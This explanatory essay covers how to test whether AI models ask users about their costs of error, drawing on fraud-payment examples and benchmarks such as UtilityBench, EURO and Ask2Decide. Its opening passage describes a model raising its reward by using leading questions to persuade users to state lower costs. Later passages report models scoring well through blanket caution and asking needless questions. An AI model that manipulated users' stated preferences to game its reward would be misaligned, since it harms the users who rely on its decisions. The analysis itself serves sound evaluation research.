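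Leading questions are harder to prevent. The software must fix the user's costs before the conversation and calculate the reward from them. If it used the costs the user stated, the model could increase its reward by persuading Ana to state lower ones. If she agreed that a fraud would cost her only 50, paying at a fraud probability of 0.2 would appear to have an expected cost of 10, when the true expected cost is 400.

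Simulated users with fixed costs should sometimes agree with a suggestion or move their answer towards a number in the question. A user who always gave the correct figure would answer "You wouldn't want to upset a supplier over this, would you?" the same way as a neutral question, so training would do nothing to remove the slanted wording. Real people are easier to influence, as the experiments in Slovic's review show. If simulated users can be influenced too, misleading them would lead to worse decisions and a lower reward. This approach still assumes that each person has true costs, and people who form their preferences while answering may not have them.

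Simulated users can also be too helpful. Deng and colleagues found that if their simulated user revealed the goal in response to any vague question, the model could earn the reward without learning to ask well, so they switched to one that gave details only when the question was specific and relevant. For costs of error, the greater danger is a simulated user who always answers correctly. A model trained with such users would learn to hold a payment after a single "yes, a fraud would be worse than four held payments". If one in ten real users of each kind answered wrongly, that policy would cost an average of 270 per invoice at a fraud probability of 0.2, compared with 190 for paying without asking.

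The simulated users should therefore sometimes make mistakes, say "a lot worse" instead of giving a number, reply "you decide", or fail to reply at all. They should do each of these as often as real users do. A developer could ask a few hundred real users about their costs of error, ask them again later in different words, and make the simulated users contradict themselves at the same rate.

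## How would one test whether a model asks at the right times?

Existing tests each cover part of the problem. Some weight a model's errors by the harm they cause, but don't include a user it can ask. Others include a user who answers questions, but usually count every failure as equally bad.

### Scoring errors by their cost

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions. Half the questions have an answer. The rest contain a false premise or lack necessary information, so the model should abstain.

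To estimate how bad each wrong answer would be, Lei and colleagues used best-worst scaling. A judge sees four questions at a time and picks the one where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. The judges were language models told to imagine an ordinary adult who relies on the wrong answer. A statistical model then turned their choices into a cost of error, L, for each question. Lei and colleagues set the median at 2, which puts the mean at about 5 and the highest at about 105. As a check, 25 graduate students judged 1,500 of the questions in the same way, and their ranking correlated with the models' at 0.71.

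Each response then earns a utility:

- 1 for a correct answer
- −L for a wrong answer
- 1 for abstaining when the question has no answer
- −C_R for abstaining when it has one

C_R is the cost of sending the user elsewhere for help, and Lei and colleagues set it at 2. If a question has an answer and the model's answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and abstaining earns −C_R. The model should therefore answer when

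p ≥ (L − C_R) / (1 + L)

This is the action threshold again, with c_FP = L − C_R and c_FN = 1 + C_R. At the highest cost, the model should be 97% sure before it answers, and at the mean cost it should be 51% sure. At the median cost, the threshold is zero because a wrong answer is no worse than an unnecessary abstention.

The overall score, UtilityAUC, also depends on which answers the model is most confident in. The researchers rank its responses by confidence, keep those above a cut-off, replace the rest with abstentions and calculate the average utility. They repeat this for every cut-off, from keeping nothing to keeping everything, and take the area under the curve. The score ranges from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. A serious mistake lowers the score more if the model was confident about it. In the main comparison, the only measure of confidence was whether the model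 had answered or abstained.

| Model | Correct, when there was an answer | Abstained, when there was none | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the 20 models on questions with an answer but ranked 14th on UtilityAUC, while Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first. More reasoning did not reliably help. It raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy from 60% to 74% but lowered its UtilityAUC from 0.748 to 0.691, because the model also answered more questions that had no answer.

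These results show that accuracy is a poor guide to utility, but they don't show that the best models weigh costs well. The right response to half the questions is to abstain, so a model can score well just by being cautious. When Lei and colleagues told four models to consider the risk of each question before answering, one model's score rose by 0.14 and another's by less than 0.01. A simple hint about refusing raised all four scores by 0.07 to 0.13.

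UtilityBench also can't reward a model for asking about costs. Each question has the same costs for every user, including Ana and Ben. The benchmark counts requests for clarification as abstentions and doesn't answer them. A model that asked Ana a useful question about a problem it could already solve would lose 2 points.

### Scoring one model for many thresholds

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a score that does allow for users with different costs. It is called EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle", where the oracle is an imaginary system that always knows which answers are right. The system being scored gives each answer a probability of being right, and a user with threshold t relies on the answer only if that probability is above t. The score is

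EURO = [(1 − t) × right answers used + t × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − t) × all right answers + t × all wrong answers]

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the system gives every right answer a probability of 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. EURO is 1 for a user with a threshold of 0.5, who uses exactly the right answers, and 0.9 for a user with a threshold of 0.9, who uses none. By the usual measure, this system has a higher calibration error than one that gives every answer a probability of 0.5, even though the second system's probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

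Calculating EURO separately for low, medium and high thresholds can show which users a system serves badly. In a test where six models called software tools, the models' own probabilities scored 0.80 for thresholds above two thirds but 0.28 for thresholds below one third. A separate estimator, trained on the models' internal activity, scored about 0.9 in both ranges. The same formula could score fraud warnings at Ana's threshold of 0.048 and Ben's of 0.857.

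Subramani and colleagues also average EURO over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives every threshold equal weight, but real users' thresholds may not be spread so evenly. Almost all the French women in the screening experiment had thresholds below 13%, so most of that average would cover thresholds that few of them had. EURO also assumes that the system already has the user's threshold, so it doesn't test whether an assistant would ask for it.

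### Scoring questions

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and had them choose the right question from a list. The leading models of the time chose correctly for over 80% of school mathematics problems but only 40 to 50% of logic and planning problems. They sometimes chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem, which established that solving a problem and finding the right question are separate skills. The scores themselves are now out of date.

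HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has a section on whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Recent published scores often combine this skill with others. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers HealthBench's mental health conversations, the five best models scored between 0.61 and 0.63 out of 1, but these scores also reflect qualities such as accuracy and communication. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians found that failures to seek necessary context were less common in GPT-5.5 Instant's responses than in those of older models or other physicians. OpenAI's list of failures does not include asking needless questions.

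Needless questions are common, though. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole test, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. When an agent did ask about a missing requirement on the information tasks, it went on to meet that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

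The number of questions is therefore a poor score. In the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked in more than twice as many sessions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Some newer tests measure separate parts of asking well. *CLEAT* (2026) reports both how often a model asks about vague requests and how often it correctly judges whether a request is vague. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat earlier ones or whose answers are already in the task. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) counts how many questions are right and how many of those lead to progress.

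None of these measures depends on how much an answer is worth. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans and assigning nurses. In each task, a human or simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. For each fact, software calculates how much the safest plan could lose if the planner didn't know whether the fact was true. That loss is the fact's value, which is zero if the same plan is best either way.

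Tang and colleagues pair many valuable facts with worthless "twins" that sound just as important. In one task, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. A model that asks about everything will learn both deadlines.

GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the four models tested. Before submitting its first plan, it learned 52% of the valuable facts and 41% of the twins. On 17 of the largest tasks, it asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the valuable facts and 39% of the twins, so it showed no preference for facts that mattered. It had more trouble getting the facts than planning with them. On a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is a plan nobody could carry out, its average loss was 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them.

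Tang and colleagues use only a model's first plan to judge its asking, because the model can learn from a rejection that something is wrong. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, asked fewer than one question per task, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans.

Ask2Decide is the closest existing test of whether a model asks about costs of error, but most of the facts it hides are about the day's work. Only 9% of the hidden facts, such as a new price, change what the plan should aim for. None of its measures depends on how much a particular operator minds each kind of error.

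### A test for questions about costs of error

A new test could keep the paired design but hide the user's costs instead. Several simulated users, some like Ana and some like Ben, would receive the same invoice, which would not reveal who was who. Their costs would change the right action only at some fraud probabilities. The missing-cost problems by Yamin and colleagues could supply cases on other subjects if a simulated user were added to answer the model's questions.

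Each model would face the cases in three conditions:

1. The costs are hidden and the model can ask.
2. The costs are hidden and the model can't ask.
3. The prompt states the costs.

Comparing the first two conditions shows what the model gains by asking. The third condition repeats the earlier tests of whether a model can use the costs it is given.

The prompt should also give the probability of fraud, the mix of users and how much a question burdens the user. Otherwise, a model that seems to ask too often may just have made different but reasonable assumptions. A harder version could withhold the probability or the mix to test how well the model estimates it.

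Four scores would cover the main ways to fail:

- **Net cost:** the expected cost of the model's actions, using each user's true costs, plus the burden of its questions. With real invoices, the cost of the errors that actually occurred would replace the expected cost.
- **Needless questions:** how often the model asks when the answer is worth less than the burden.
- **Missed questions:** how often it fails to ask when the answer is worth more.
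- **Use of the answer:** how often the action differs between users who need different actions and stays the same between users who don't.

The second and third scores have to depend on what the model knew before it asked. When the fraud probability is 0.2, asking a user like Ben is not needless, because the model couldn't know which kind of user it had.

For the fourth score, some pairs of users should have different costs but need the same action. At a fraud probability of 0.2, the assistant should hold the payment both for Ana, whose cost ratio is 20, and for a user whose ratio is 60. If it treats them differently, it is reacting to the ratio without comparing it with the threshold.

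Suppose the test has four invoices, with fraud probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.95. Each goes to ten users, three like Ana and seven like Ben, and each question has a burden of 5. An answer is worth 96 for the third invoice, 1.5 for the second and nothing for the other two, so the model should ask only about the third. In the table, a model that has no answer from the user takes the action that is best on average.

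| Policy | Net cost | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt states the costs | 2,655 | – | – |
| Ask at 0.2 only, and use the answer | 2,720 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Always ask, and use the answer | 2,855 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Never ask | 3,630 | 0 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Ask at 0.05 only, and use the answer | 3,665 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Ask at 0.2 only, but ignore the answer | 3,680 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

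The model that always asks has a net cost 135 higher than the selective one. Its 30 extra questions add a burden of 150 and save only 15, all of it at 0.05, where holding Ana's payment is slightly better. Three of the policies ask ten questions each, but their net costs differ by up to 960. The last policy asks no needless questions and misses no necessary ones, yet it still does worst, so the test also needs to check whether the model uses the answer.

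### Who sets the price of a question?

The ranking depends on the burden that the tester assigns to each question. Asking only at 0.2 is best if that burden is between 0.5 and 96, so the tester doesn't need a precise value in this example. Below 0.5, always asking would be better than asking only at 0.2, and above 96, never asking would be best.

Lei and colleagues faced a similar choice when they set the penalty for unnecessary abstention, and they recalculated the scores for penalties from 0 to 64. The ranking of models was fairly stable between 0.5 and 4, changed more noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16 upwards. A test of asking should likewise publish results for a range of penalties for asking.

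The price a test assigns to each question should come from users, because developers have an interest in the result. They could raise the price to favor an assistant that rarely asks, or lower it to favor one that asks constantly. Researchers could offer people small payments to answer questions at different times of day and see which offers they accept. They should fix the range of prices before they see any model's score.

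The assumed mix of users also matters. Tang and colleagues avoid assuming one by considering only the worst case. At a fraud probability of 0.2, the safest action without an answer is to pay, which could cost a user 320 more than the right action. At 0.05, the figure is 5. But this method gives a rare user as much weight as a common one, so a single user with extreme costs could make almost any question look worthwhile.

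### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer service tasks. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people but up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less. When the researchers wrote a prompt to correct these faults in one simulator, its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

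Real people also leave mistakes uncorrected. In Ask2Decide, 43% of the human operators' replies to a wrong plan withheld the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulator's. Tang and colleagues used the human conversations to build a more realistic simulator, which withheld the fact 48% of the time. Individual scores varied with the simulator, but with either one, far more first plans failed when the model had to ask for facts than when it had them all. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to detect large differences.

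Small differences between models are less trustworthy. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a test might not reveal that an assistant misunderstands how some people describe their costs. A simulator can also be biased towards one agent. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), four sets of checks all failed to detect this bias, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

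A simulation's rules can also remove useful behaviour. The simulated user in *iPrefBench* (2026) answers only what the agent explicitly asks. This makes the test stricter, but a real user such as Ana might respond to "Is there anything I should know about this supplier?" by explaining why a delay would or wouldn't hurt her.

Simulated users also have fixed costs of error, but real people's costs may not be fixed. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulated users and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

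### Why satisfaction ratings may mislead

People's ratings often disagree with the results, although asking users whether they were satisfied would be simpler. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement arose because the check accepted only one final state of the company's records.

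Ratings of an assistant that handles payments would also depend on luck. If it pays Ana's invoice without asking when the probability of fraud is 0.2, the invoice is genuine four times out of five, and she will probably be pleased with the quick service. She notices every needless question but can't tell when the assistant should have asked one. A model trained or chosen using her ratings could therefore ask too little. Ratings are still useful for measuring how much the questions annoyed her.

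Another problem with ratings by language models is that GPT-5.1 rated the quality of the customer service conversations more generously than people did, especially on how human the agent seemed and whether the rater would use it again.

### A trial with real users

The most informative trial would randomly assign people to four versions of an assistant that handles their own payments for several months:

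1. It never asks about costs and uses the best default from a survey of similar people.
2. It asks once, when the person starts using it, and keeps the answer.
3. It asks only when the answer is worth more than the burden.
4. It asks about every doubtful payment.

All four versions would use the same fraud estimates and calculate the threshold in ordinary software, so any difference in results would come from the asking. The first version needs a good default, because beating a careless one would prove little about the value of asking.

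Before the trial, independent researchers would measure each person's costs of error twice, weeks apart and in different formats, without showing the assistant the answers. They would use those costs to score the assistant's errors, because the assistant could have influenced any answers it collected itself. They would then add the measured burden of its questions. By comparing the two measurements, they could also identify people whose answers are unstable and check whether asking helps those people at all.

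Real fraud is too rare to provide enough cases, so the researchers would add staged invoices, with the participants' consent, and cover any losses. They would also need to recruit enough people with unusual costs. If three users in ten are like Ana, a group of 100 would include only about 30 people whose payments would change after a question when the probability of fraud is 0.2. The researchers could use the first measurements to recruit more of these people, then weight the results to match the population.

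The comparison between the second and third versions matters most for the burden on users. If asking once works as well as asking selectively, an assistant can get nearly all the benefit from a single question at the start.
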